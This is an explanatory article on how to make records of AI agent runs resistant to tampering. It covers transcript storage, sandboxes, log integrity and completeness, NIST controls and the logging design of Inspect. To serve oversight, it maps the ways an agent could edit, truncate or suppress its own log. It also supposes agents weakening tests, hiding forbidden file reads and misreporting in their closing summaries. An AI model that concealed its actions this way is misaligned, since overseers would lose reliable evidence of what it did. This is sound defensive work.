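# Tamper-resistant evidence of what an AI agent did

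## What an agent run leaves behind, and what makes it evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in repeated steps. It uses these tools to run shell commands, edit files, search the web and send requests to other services. The software around the model usually records each run's messages, tool calls and results, in order, in a file called a transcript. Developers read transcripts to find bugs, evaluators to decide whether a test score is genuine, and investigators after something has gone wrong.

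All of these readers need the file to match what happened. But an agent that can run commands and write files can often write to its own transcript too, and a careful edit to a plain text file leaves no mark in the text. Whether a record counts as evidence therefore depends on who could have altered it or kept entries out of it. That has always included the user, the system's administrator and the company that operates the service, and it now includes the agent as well.

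### One run, part by part

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, someone asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, sends the model its context, receives its tool calls and passes them on for execution. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

The model's first output is a request to run the test suite. The harness reads the request and starts the command, ideally inside a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine with restricted access. On a laptop, the sandbox is often just a set of limits that the operating system puts on the command's processes. Three tests fail. The harness collects the output and sends it back to the model along with everything that came before. The model then outputs requests to read the source, make an edit,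 run the tests again, and so on, until it produces a message with no tool call, which ends the loop. Throughout the run, a component called the recorder observes these steps and writes entries about them. In Claude Code, the recorder is part of the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one such step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The request is a structured item containing the tool's name, the command (here, one that displays a README file), the directory and a call identifier. The result is a second item with the same identifier and the command's output. The harness appends both to the input for the next query because the model needs them to continue, so a transcript is roughly this list saved to disk. The transcript has to be saved separately because Codex replaces the list with a shorter one when it grows too long for the model, after which the model's working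 context is no longer a full account of the run.

The run also leaves behind the edited code, the model's closing message, and perhaps some entries in the operating system's logs. Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it changes on the machine, and that the closing message (such as "I added the file you asked for") mostly signals that the loop is over. The closing message is weak evidence because it is the agent's own account of its work.

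An agent's action also involves more than the request and the result. A test command starts a process, which loads files that the agent may have just edited, and those files can start further processes. The running task is the agent's actions in one run plus every process those actions start, directly or indirectly.

### What the running task can reach

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent on a developer's own machine can run any command the user could run, and the harness writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the user's home directory. Without further restrictions, the agent therefore has the same rights over this transcript as the user. Claude Code checks permissions before running a command, but the check is based on the command as written, and an allowed command may do more than its name suggests. The University of Vermont warns its staff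 that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured.

A sandbox improves this considerably. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an optional one in which the operating system lets shell commands and their child processes write only to the working directory, and denies them the harness's settings files. These commands therefore normally can't write to a transcript in the home directory. However, the sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file-editing tools, which go through the permission checks instead. If the sandbox can't start, the harness by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Whether the agent could have altered the transcript of a particular run therefore depends on several settings, and someone who receives only the transcript would need to find out what those settings were at the time.

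Codex starts out more restricted. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a local sandbox that is on by default and typically limits writes to the current workspace and temporary directories. A few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including Codex's own configuration folder. The sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers (MCP is a common standard for connecting outside tools to an agent) have to enforce their own limits. Codex can also export its events to an outside collector if someone enables this in a configuration file.

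A hosted agent's log can be kept outside the environment where the agent's code runs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first put the session log, harness and sandbox of its hosted service in a single container, so the agent's code shared an environment with its own log. Anthropic then moved the harness out. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting back a string. The log is kept outside both, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as an append-only list of every model call, tool call and result.

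The stated reasons for the separation were crashes, debugging and the safety of credentials, with no mention of evidence. The separation still helps, because Anthropic describes no way for code in the sandbox to reach the log. Keeping the running task away from old entries doesn't make new ones true, though, because code in the sandbox still controls the string that comes back. If an agent has edited a test runner so that it always prints "all tests passed", the log will preserve that line faithfully.

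### Debugging, assessment, investigation

How much any of this matters depends on what the record is for.

Local transcripts are good enough for debugging, where someone wants to know why a run failed. If the transcript is misleading, they lose an afternoon, but they can usually run the task again. Anthropic lists rewinding, resuming and forking a session as the uses of its local file, none of which requires proof.

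An assessor needs to know what the agent did and whether the score is valid. If the auth.ts job is a benchmark item and the tests pass at the end, the assessor wants to know whether the agent repaired the code or weakened the tests. That question matters only if the agent might have weakened the tests, and an agent that would do so is also the one most likely to interfere with the record of what it did. Errors in the record would then be concentrated in the disputed runs, so its accuracy in nearly all the others offers little reassurance.

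Investigating an incident is harder still, because often nobody can repeat the run. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and the firms deploying agents should by default store complete inputs and outputs for the model and every component around it, with timestamps, session identifiers and the model version. They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the outputs to find out why the assistant complied. An attacker who can steer an agent that far also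 has a clear motive to tamper with the log.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's security team uses ordinary security logs alongside Codex logs. The security logs show that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a network connection. The team uses the Codex logs to work out what the user asked for and what the agent was trying to do, which helps it distinguish expected behaviour, honest mistakes and real trouble. If a running task could edit the Codex logs but not the security logs, the record of events would survive but the explanation could be wrong. A wrong explanation may be worse than none, because people use it to decide whether to investigate further.

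### Integrity, completeness, authenticity of origin

Whether a log can be trusted depends on at least three separate properties. A log has integrity if its entries are as the recorder first wrote them. It is complete if every action that should have been recorded has an entry. It has authenticity of origin if it came from the recorder and the run it is attributed to.

Suppose the auth.ts run consisted of four actions: a test run with three failures, a read, an edit, and a test run that passed.

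- *Integrity alone.* A user's own script logged only the edit and the last test run. Nobody has touched the file since, and the user hands it over as the harness's transcript. The entries are as first written, but half the run is missing and the label is false.
- *Completeness alone.* A colleague retypes all four actions from the screen into a new file and puts one failure where there were three. Every action has an entry. One entry is wrong, and the harness never wrote the file.
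- *Authenticity of origin alone.* An investigator copies the harness's transcript straight from the right machine. It is the file from that run, but someone had already deleted the first test run and reworded the edit.

The last case is a little artificial, because a digital signature checks origin and integrity together. It covers the exact content, so an edited file would fail the check. But a signature only proves that someone with the key signed those bytes. If the running task could use the key, readers cannot use the signature to tell the recorder's entries from the task's.

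Signing a log does not make it complete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a log shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent retried with different content, and that a human approved the second attempt. Every entry is accurate, but an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. The paper also distinguishes between an action that is merely present in the log and one that an auditor can reconstruct. An entry that records a database call without its arguments satisfies completeness, but an auditor can't use it to reconstruct the call.

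They also leave open how to distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred but was not recorded, and suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. The event log of GitHub's command-line agent already has similar markers, with one pair of turn-start and turn-end events for each call to the model. An auditor could spot a start without an end in the log itself, but to notice that a whole pair had been deleted, they would need an independent count, such as the model provider's own tally of calls.

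Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation because nobody can rely on a record's other properties if someone may have changed it undetected. That seems right, but completeness deserves nearly as much weight, because an agent trying to hide an action doesn't need to alter the record if it can keep the action from being recorded.

### Tamper-resistant against whom?

A record is tamper-resistant if a stated party cannot alter it, and tamper-evident if an alteration can be detected afterwards. Tamper-evidence is usually easier to get, and it may be enough for assessment, because the assessor can throw out the damaged run and repeat it. It is less useful after an incident, because the investigator learns that the record is bad and has no other. Even tamper-evidence is uncommon so far. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or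 cryptographically protected records.

Neither term means much until someone names the party that might interfere with the record. To interfere, that party needs write authority, which is the power to create, change, delete or suppress entries, directly or through the recorder's settings, keys or storage.

| Party | Transcript on the user's own machine | Log kept by a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
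| Running task | Can change it if no sandbox stands in the way | No route, if the log sits outside the sandbox as Anthropic describes |
| User | Can change it | Only what the service's interface allows |
| Administrator | Can change it | Only what the interface and the contract allow |
| Operating company | Decides what the harness writes, but need not hold the file | Can change it, since it runs the log, the harness and the sandbox |

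On a laptop, the first two rows tend to be the same, because the running task usually acts under the user's account. Unless it is sandboxed, it can edit any file that the user can edit freely. In the hosted column, the difficulty is in the bottom row. Even if the agent can't alter a log, readers may still have to rely entirely on the company whose agent it records.

### Anderson's three requirements

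Anderson (1972) addressed a closely related problem in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. The report's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism, and they apply to a recorder with little change.

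1. *It must be tamper-proof.* Anderson thought the reason obvious: if someone can tamper with the mechanism, its checks are worthless. For a recorder, the running task must have no write authority over the record, by any path.
2. *It must always be invoked.* If the checks are suspended for some programs, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. For a recorder, every action in scope must pass a point where the recorder sees it. A tool server or background process that acts out of its sight has to be trusted as if it were part of the recorder.
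3. *It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.* Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold. Anderson's counterexample was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A harness that also manages context, permissions, plug-ins and subagents looks like a poor candidate on the same grounds, and a small separate program that receives events and appends them looks like a better one.

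The analogy is weak in one respect, because a reference monitor blocks any access it has not approved, while a recorder might only observe actions. If such a recorder fails, the work can continue unrecorded. A harness can close part of that gap by not executing a tool call until the recorder has stored an entry for it. Anderson also left several problems outside the concept, including user identification, physical security, communications protection and faulty hardware. A recorder also relies on other measures to handle all of these.

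Anderson was also sceptical of the "tiger teams" that tested systems by trying to break in. He argued that when such a team fails, the system's security is still unknown. Similarly, if an agent has not altered its transcript in a thousand runs, those runs are evidence of how it behaves, but they don't show what it could do in the next one.

So the test for a record is which files, processes, settings, keys or services would let the running task change or suppress it. For the auth.ts job on a laptop, the file is the transcript in the home directory, and the process is the harness, which may run under the same account as the agent's commands. The settings include the switch that turns event export on or off. Keys matter if they are used to sign entries or log in to where the entries are stored, and services matter if the sandbox can reach the collector over the network. Each item has to be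 checked separately for suppression as well as change, because if export is switched off before the first command, the collector has no entries to check for alteration.

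## Transcripts the agent can edit: good for debugging, weak as proof

Transcripts stored on the user's own machine are excellent for debugging a coding agent, but much worse for auditing it if the agent could have edited them. Most people who want to know what an agent did start with these files, and *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) calls them "the richest source of truth" for both purposes. A short calculation shows how much the agent's ability to edit them weakens them as audit evidence.

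### Where the files are, and whose they are

Claude Code keeps one plaintext file per session in the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, each line is an object in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The file contains messages, tool calls, results, records of requests to the model and some metadata. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, and the shortest period a user can set is one day. Sessions from the desktop app stay until someone sets an age limit.

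The transcript file covers only the conversation. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* points out that a session doesn't include the file system, so the transcript contains the edit the agent requested but no snapshot of the disk afterwards.

Codex also keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Vaughan describes one file per session, sorted by date, with the prompts, responses, tool calls, approval decisions and token counts. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists no age limit for these files.

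Some agents save their transcripts elsewhere. SWE-agent, a research agent for fixing software issues, saves a file of thoughts, actions and observations for each task, in a folder named after the user and the experiment. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, writes to its current working directory. The company's *Trajectory Format* describes two files there, one for completed conversations and one for those that failed or stopped early.

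Which folder holds the transcripts matters less than which account owns it. On a laptop, the agent's commands usually run under that same account. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes Codex's local files as per-user state, and Anthropic warns that operating-system file permissions are the only protection for Claude Code's transcripts. Those permissions separate one account from another, but not two programs that the same person is running.

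A transcript's location matters when a sandbox limits writes to the working directory. Any later run in that directory can still edit the Hermes files stored there, but not a transcript in the home directory. Codex also has a full-access mode with no sandbox, which OpenAI suggests for people who run Codex inside a container where its own sandbox won't start. The container protects the rest of the machine, but if the harness also runs inside it, the agent's commands can reach the transcript.

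### Finding the call that went wrong

These files exist mainly so that people can continue their work. Resuming a session in Claude Code or Codex saves the user from explaining the task again. Branching a session copies the conversation into a new one, so the user can still go back to the original.

Evaluators use transcripts to compare runs. Microsoft's *Trajectory Format* lists re-grading and comparison among the uses of its saved files. Harbor, a framework for testing agents, can load an earlier transcript so evaluators can run the same task with and without the prior context. Transcripts are also convenient for sharing the details of a run, and Poolside, which makes coding agents, suggests that customers use them this way with its support team.

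Suppose an agent has fixed auth.ts and the tests pass on the developer's machine, but one fails on a colleague's. The developer opens the transcript. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, each line has a timestamp, the working directory and a link to the preceding message. Each tool result also has the identifier of the call it answers and an error flag.

A search for the error flag turns up two results in a run of forty calls. One is the original test run with its three failures. The other is a command to install a newer version of a library for login tokens, which timed out. The developer uses the identifier to find the call and reads on from there. In its next message, the agent says it will continue with the installed version, and its next edit uses a function that the newer version no longer has. The colleague has the newer version. The developer installs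 it, runs the tests, and gets the same failure.

The transcript only had to suggest where to look, because the developer could check the suggestion against the code.

Now suppose the developer wants to know whether the agent read a password file it was told to leave alone. A search of the same transcript finds no call that reads the file. The developer can't confirm this by running the code again, because reading a file normally doesn't change its contents. They know only that the transcript has no entry for it, so they need to know why that might be.

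### Harmless gaps and deliberate ones

An incomplete or odd-looking record often has a harmless cause. Anthropic and OpenAI document many ways an honest run can produce one, but in each case someone could also produce a similar record deliberately.

| What the reader finds | Harmless cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| No file for the run | The retention period ended, or the user had turned transcripts off | Someone deleted the file or turned transcripts off to hide the run |
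| The oldest entries are missing | The harness trimmed a history file to a size limit | Someone cut them |
| A tool call has no result | The harness crashed, or the output went to another branch | Someone removed the result |
| A tool result stops short | The harness limits how much output it stores | Someone shortened it |
| A summary stands in for earlier messages | The conversation had grown too long for the model | Someone replaced the messages |
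| Two lines of work are mixed together | Two terminals had the same session open | Someone inserted entries later |

Claude Code deletes its logs after 30 days by default, which alone removes a lot of evidence. Willison (2025), a software developer who had 379 MB of these logs, calls the deletion "nasty" and recommends raising the limit to 99,999 days, or about 274 years.

The trimming in the second row applies to history.jsonl, a file Codex keeps alongside the session files. A change to Codex's code, *Trim history.jsonl when history.max_bytes is set*, makes the program drop the oldest lines and rewrite the file whenever it exceeds a limit the user has set. The harness itself therefore deletes old entries, which an investigator would find suspicious if an agent did it.

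A crash can also leave a transcript incomplete. OpenAI's Codex stores one JSON object per line so that whatever it wrote before a crash will generally still be valid, according to *feat: save session transcripts when using Rust CLI*. But the command that was running at the time may already have changed something, and its result never reached the file. When the user resumes a Claude Code session after a crash, the harness doesn't repeat the interrupted call.

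A missing result can also come from branching. If the user branches a Claude Code session while a command is running in the background, the command keeps running and its output appears in the new branch. Someone who receives only the original session sees a command with no output.

Anthropic's Claude Code can compact a long conversation, replacing it with a structured summary. When someone resumes a compacted session, Claude Code loads the latest summary and leaves out the messages it covers. Anyone who reads the resumed session instead of the file on disk therefore sees only a summary of the early steps, and even a fair summary may omit a single forbidden call.

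An auditor can also miss entries that are present. Anthropic treats the format of its transcript lines as internal and changes it between versions, so after an update an auditor's search script can stop recognising tool calls and will then report no problems.

The file alone can't settle which column of the table applies, because a change to plain text leaves no sign of who made it. The modification date is little help because the harness writes to the file throughout the run. The links between messages might expose a clumsy deletion, but they are ordinary text in the same file, so anyone who can edit the entries can edit the links. (Hash chains are an attempt to make such repairs detectable.)

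The harness also lets users modify and move the file. Anthropic provides functions for renaming and tagging saved sessions, and a user can resume a session on a different machine by putting its file at the matching path there. This is convenient for developers, but it makes a file's presence in the right folder weak evidence of where it came from.

If a tool reads a file that contains a password, the transcript records the password in plain text. Anthropic therefore suggests that people worried about exposure keep transcripts for less time or don't write them at all. This is reasonable advice, but following it leaves less evidence of what the agent did.

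### What a clean transcript is worth

Suppose 5% of runs include a forbidden act, such as reading the password file, and the recorder logs 95% of these acts. Let t be the chance that an agent that has committed the act then removes the entry. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly a clean transcript weakens as evidence when t rises.

In 20,000 runs, the act occurs 1,000 times. The recorder misses 50 of these and writes an entry for the other 950.

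- At t = 0, no agent removes anything. The clean transcripts come from the 19,000 innocent runs and the 50 missed ones, so the chance that a run with a clean transcript included the act is 50 in 19,050, or about 0.26%.
- At t = 0.5, agents remove 475 of the 950 entries. Now 525 of 19,525 clean transcripts hide the act, or about 2.7%.
- At t = 1, every transcript is clean and the chance is 5%, which is what the assessor believed before opening the file.

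The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the prior chance of the act and c is the chance that the recorder catches it, then

P(act | clean transcript) = p(1 − c + ct) / [p(1 − c + ct) + (1 − p)]

The term 1 − c + ct is the chance that, when the agent misbehaves, the transcript doesn't show it, either because the recorder missed the act (1 − c) or because the agent removed the entry (ct).

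This calculation assumes that innocent runs always leave clean transcripts, and that when an agent removes an entry, the edited transcript looks innocent. It also assumes that the recorder catches 95% of acts even when the agent is trying to avoid it, which is probably generous. It leaves out accidental losses. If the harness accidentally loses 10% of the relevant entries, the figure at t = 0 rises from 0.26% to 0.76%. Deliberate removal with t = 0.1 has the same effect, so an assessor with a clean file should worry about both.

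A 5% prior is plausible for a routine check. After an incident, investigators usually already have some reason to suspect the agent. If they start at 50%, a clean transcript brings the chance down to about 4.8% at t = 0 but only to 34% at t = 0.5.

Most agents probably never touch their transcripts. This suggests that t may be low, but t covers only agents that have something to hide, so it could still be high. In the example with t = 1, agents alter only 950 of 20,000 transcripts, leaving more than 95% untouched, yet those edits remove every entry that could have exposed the act.

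An assessor who isn't sure about t can use an average. If they think there is a 90% chance that this agent would never remove an entry and a 10% chance that it always would, t is 0.1 and the result is 0.76%. That is nearly three times the figure for a file the agent could not edit, though it may still be acceptable for low-stakes work.

Nobody can get the 90% figure for t by reading more transcripts of the same kind, because a well-edited transcript looks the same as an untouched one. Estimating t would require tests in which a second record, which the agent couldn't alter, showed what had happened. Even then, the estimate would be for a particular model under particular conditions, and an agent might behave differently when it had more to lose.

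### Entries that count against the agent

A transcript entry that shows the agent doing something forbidden is much stronger evidence than the absence of such an entry, because an agent that wants to hide what it did has a reason to delete the entry and almost never a reason to invent one.

Suppose a false entry of this kind turns up in 0.1% of innocent runs. At t = 0.5, finding an entry raises the chance that the act occurred from 5% to about 96%. At t = 0.9, the chance rises to 83%. So even when agents usually delete the evidence, the few incriminating entries that remain are still worth taking seriously.

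These figures depend heavily on how common false entries are. If they appear in 1% of innocent runs, the 96% falls to 71%. Others besides the agent can also write to the file. A developer who deleted a database by hand could add an entry to blame the agent, and a reader could attribute one person's instruction to another if two terminals had shared a session. So an incriminating entry in an editable file isn't conclusive either, but it gives an investigator a command, a time and perhaps a file name to compare with other traces on the machine, which a clean transcript doesn't.

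In an editable transcript, an entry deserves less weight when it helps whoever could have written it than when it counts against them. For example, Codex transcripts include approval decisions, and an agent that had run a dangerous command would benefit from an entry showing that the user approved it. An agent would also benefit from an entry showing that its tests passed.

### The agent's own summary

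The agent's closing summary is weaker evidence still. An agent has to take a further action to delete a tool call that the harness has recorded, but it can keep the call out of its summary just by not mentioning it. A short summary of forty calls leaves most of them out anyway. If there is a 5% chance that the agent read the password file, and an agent that had read it would fail to mention it nine times in ten, a summary that doesn't mention it lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

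The omission need not be dishonest. After compaction, the model may no longer have the relevant step in its context. Models can also be bad at this kind of record-keeping. In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, a user describes asking Claude to keep a transcript of their work together. Claude sometimes forgot, and sometimes produced "transcripts" that contained summaries. Despite repeated questions, it also failed to mention that Claude Code was already saving a complete transcript of every session. This is only one person's experience.

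Asking the agent later what it did doesn't add much evidence. Anthropic describes how a script can reopen a saved session and ask for a summary of what changed. This is handy for writing a change log, but the summary is still the agent's own account, based on a file the agent may have been able to edit.

An admission in the summary deserves more weight, for the same reason an incriminating entry does. If the agent reports in the summary that it opened the password file, the developer should change the passwords before working out the details.

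## Placing the recorder outside the task's reach

Estimating how often an agent with something to hide would remove the evidence is hard. Putting the record where the agent's commands can't reach it is usually easier, and makes the problem one of system administration rather than of predicting the agent's behaviour. Most of the work is finding every route by which the running task could change the record or stop new entries, and then deciding which routes are worth closing.

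### Mapping write authority

A recorder depends on at least eight things: the log file, the directory that holds it, the recorder's own process, its configuration and environment variables, its credentials, its clock, its disk space and, if it sends entries elsewhere, its network path. Someone mapping these dependencies marks whether the running task can change each one, exhaust it, or do neither. They mark exhaustion separately because a task without permission to edit the log can still prevent new entries by filling the disk.

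The table does this for two arrangements. One is a coding agent on a laptop with no sandbox and no administrator rights. The other is Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), using the default Docker container described in UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. Inspect's log is on the host, the machine that runs the containers.

| The recorder's dependency | Agent on a laptop, no sandbox | Inspect with its default Docker sandbox |
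|---|---|---|
| Log file | Can change | Neither |
| Directory | Can change | Neither |
| Recorder process | Can stop it | Neither, though it must handle whatever the sandbox returns |
| Configuration and environment variables | Can change, usually with effect from the next start | Neither |
| Credentials | Can read any that the user can read | Neither, if the evaluator puts none in the sandbox |
| Clock | Neither | Neither |
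| Disk space | Can exhaust | Can exhaust, if the container's storage and the log share a disk |
| Network path | Can exhaust | Neither, because the container has no network |

The directory has its own row because on Linux and macOS, the right to delete or rename a file normally depends on the permissions of the directory that holds it. If the agent can write to the directory, it can replace a read-only log with another file of the same name.

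Changes to configuration often affect the next run more than the current one. UK AISI warns that an agent with write access to a single shared folder on the host could rewrite the file that defines the sandbox, giving later runs more privileges than the evaluator intended. The map therefore also has to cover earlier runs on the same machine.

According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect's function for reading files out of a Docker sandbox previously unpacked archives on the host. The agent controlled the contents of these archives, and unpacking them could fill the host's disk. Until UK AISI fixed this in October 2026, a task with no access to the log file might still have been able to stop the log from growing by filling the disk.

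A map of what the agent can access will contain mistakes if it is based only on configuration files, so someone should also test it. They can log in to the agent's account, inside the agent's container, and try to alter a dummy log. They should record the software version with the results, because an update can change what the agent can access.

### From the same account to another organisation

If the recorder and the agent's commands run under the same account, the log is protected only against accidents. This arrangement needs no extra setup and is common. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for a personal AI agent, states that sandboxing is off by default. Inspect can have the same problem. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* describes a "local" option that runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and recommends it only for people already inside another sandbox.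 UK AISI's *eval logs* gives the default log location as a folder under the current working directory. An evaluator who uses the local option and the default log location without an outer sandbox leaves the log where the agent can edit it.

If the recorder runs under a separate account and no other ordinary account can write to the log or its directory, the agent's commands can't edit entries or stop the recorder. This requires some setup on each machine. But an agent that gains administrator rights can act as any account. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* advises evaluators not to count on a restricted user inside a container, because a capable model may become root, the account with full rights there. If the harness stays in the user's account and passes events to the recorder, the running task could also interfere with the harness. Old entries would remain intact, but new ones could be false or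 missing, so the harness has to move out of the user's account too.

Linux can also mark a file as append-only. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then allows additions to the file but blocks attempts to overwrite, shorten, rename or delete it. Only a process with a particular privilege can remove the mark, so an agent that obtains the privilege can remove it. A recorder without the privilege can't rewrite its old entries, even if it is faulty or hijacked, though it can still add false ones. An automatic clean-up like Claude Code's 30-day deletion would fail, so someone with the privilege has to do it.

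A container separates the agent from the recorder more cleanly. The agent's commands run inside it, with their own view of files and processes, while the harness, recorder and log stay outside. Becoming root in the container then doesn't by itself give access to the log. However, containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let the agent escape. Careless configuration, such as exposing a writable host folder or the socket that controls Docker, is probably a more common weakness. The evaluator also has to copy files in and out. For more protection, UK AISI suggests gVisor, which runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host. A gVisor sandbox starts in tens of milliseconds, according to the documentation of Ray, a framework for distributed computing.

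A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the small virtual machines that Docker now uses for coding agents. They use more memory and start more slowly than gVisor sandboxes, and their isolation has deliberate openings. Docker documents that several of these machines can share a writable store of agent skills, so one agent can modify scripts that another later uses. Some tool servers also run on the host, outside the virtual machine. The separate kernel would not protect a log kept in a shared writable folder.

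With the log on another machine, the logging service can accept new entries but offer no way to edit or delete existing ones. Entries that have arrived then survive even if the agent takes over the whole machine it runs on, although it could send false entries or none from that point on. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) uses this design for supercomputers, with a program on each computing node collecting evidence and a central verifier keeping the audit ledger.

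Sending log entries to a second machine only works if the sending machine's credentials let it add entries and nothing else. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that a machine running an agent for a DevOps team usually holds cloud credentials, SSH keys and access to production infrastructure. If one of those credentials also administers the logging service, the second machine adds very little protection.

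It can be easier to move the agent away from the log than to move the log. With Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, the sandbox runs at a cloud provider while the Inspect process stays on the evaluator's computer. The evaluator needs an account with the provider and a network connection, but no separate logging service.

The operating company's administrators can still alter the log under all these arrangements. Having another organisation administer the log prevents this, but it requires a contract and discloses the log's contents to that organisation, including passwords and customer data. The other organisation still can't tell whether an entry was true when it arrived.

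### What NIST asks for in AU-9

Government security standards dealt with most of this long before AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53. Its control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when it detects any of these. Seven optional enhancements go further:

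1. Write audit trails to hardware-enforced write-once media.
2. Store the records on a physically different system or component from the one under audit.
3. Use cryptography to protect the integrity of the records and the audit tools.
4. Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage the logging.
5. Require two people to authorise chosen operations, such as moving or deleting records.
6. Give chosen privileged users read-only access to the records.
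7. Store the records on a component with a different operating system.

NIST justifies the fourth enhancement by noting that people who have privileged access to a system and are also the subject of its audit may inhibit logging or modify the records. An agent with a shell is in the same position. The seventh enhancement protects against a flaw that affects both the audited system and the log store. The risk of a shared flaw is also a reason to prefer a virtual machine to a container.

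NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) requires only the basic control for low-impact systems. Moderate-impact systems must also restrict who manages logging, and high-impact systems must add separate storage and cryptographic protection to that. These baselines omit the other four of the seven enhancements.

AU-9 has a weakness when applied to agents because it covers only unauthorised changes. On a laptop, the agent often has the user's authority to edit the transcript, so an organisation could satisfy AU-9's wording with a record that is useless as evidence. To prevent this, the organisation would first have to decide that the agent is not authorised to alter records of its own work, and then give it an account that lacks permission to do so.

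### Inspect and the agents it runs

In Inspect's standard arrangement, the evaluation process on the host queries the model, runs each tool's code and writes the log. Only work that a tool explicitly sends to the sandbox container runs there. If the model asks to run the auth.ts tests, the tool's code on the host sends the command into the container and gets the output back. Code in the container cannot access the log unless the evaluator creates a way to reach it.

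Until mid-October 2026, an evaluator could give an agent a route to the host by sharing a writable host folder with the container. Inspect now blocks this for Docker sandboxes unless the evaluator explicitly allows it. It also rejects a read-only share if the container's privileges could make the share writable. These checks cover only shared folders. UK AISI notes that an agent may still reach the host if its container runs in privileged mode, or if the evaluator has given the container access to a host device or Docker's control socket.

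Even in this arrangement, the log can be wrong. If a command prints more than 10 MB to one output stream, Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the end of the output and raise no error. UK AISI's changelog for October 2026 also lists two fixes to the recording code. One prevents agent commands from bypassing transcript recording. The other corrects a bug that could change logged model inputs and outputs if an agent later edited a message in place. Stronger sandbox containment wouldn't have fixed these bugs, because they were in the code that writes the log. Anyone relying on an Inspect log needs to know which version of Inspect produced it.

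Agents such as Claude Code and Codex come with their own harness, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* runs the whole harness inside the sandbox. A small proxy in the sandbox passes the harness's model requests to the Inspect process on the host, which forwards them to the model and records each request and response.

The host has a first-hand record of the commands the model requested, but not of their execution. The harness in the sandbox runs each command and reports the result in its next request to the model. UK AISI describes the resulting transcript as "the agent's own account of its tool use". If the task has interfered with the harness, the log on the host could show a successful test run that never took place.

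A process with root in the sandbox can alter the model's response after the host has recorded it, so the harness may receive a different command from the one in the log. By default, any process in the sandbox can send its own requests to the model, and Inspect can't distinguish these from the harness's. UK AISI tells evaluators who need a reliable record of tool calls to use an agent whose loop runs in Inspect itself.

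Evaluators who want to test Claude Code as people use it can't easily follow that advice, because replacing the harness changes what they are testing. They can still move selected tools to the host. These are known as bridged tools in Inspect, which runs them itself and records every call, including those it denies. By default, Inspect executes a call only if the model proposed it with the same arguments, and only once per proposal. An evaluator mainly worried about what the agent does to a database, for example, could make a bridged tool the only way to reach the database and accept a weaker record of everything else.

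This check doesn't work with every agent. With most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a script that calls the tools, so the individual calls never appear as proposals and Inspect denies them. The evaluator has to turn off the proposal check for those tools. Inspect still logs each call but no longer guarantees that the model proposed it.

### Session state in Managed Agents and the Agents SDK

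Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps its log outside both the harness and the sandbox and uses it to recover from crashes. In the original single-container version, Anthropic lost the session whenever the container failed. Now the harness writes each event to the log as it works, and if it crashes, a new harness fetches the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic therefore has a practical reason to keep the log complete, since a missing event could make a resumed session go wrong.

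Anthropic keeps credentials away from the code the agent runs. For tools on other services, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. Anthropic did this to stop attackers from stealing tokens and starting new sessions. The same precaution helps protect a log of the agent's actions, because a stolen token with rights over the log would defeat its separation from the agent.

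OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers run the harness outside the sandbox but doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* explains that the harness can keep audit logs, human review and recovery state outside any one container, but it also shows an arrangement with the harness inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* recommends that developers design for attempts to hijack the agent and steal data, and gives this as a reason to keep the harness apart from where the model's code runs. In a forum post about the same release, OpenAI says the two can run on the same machine or separately. So knowing that a company built its agent with this SDK doesn't show where the log is or who can change it.

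### One tool call, step by step

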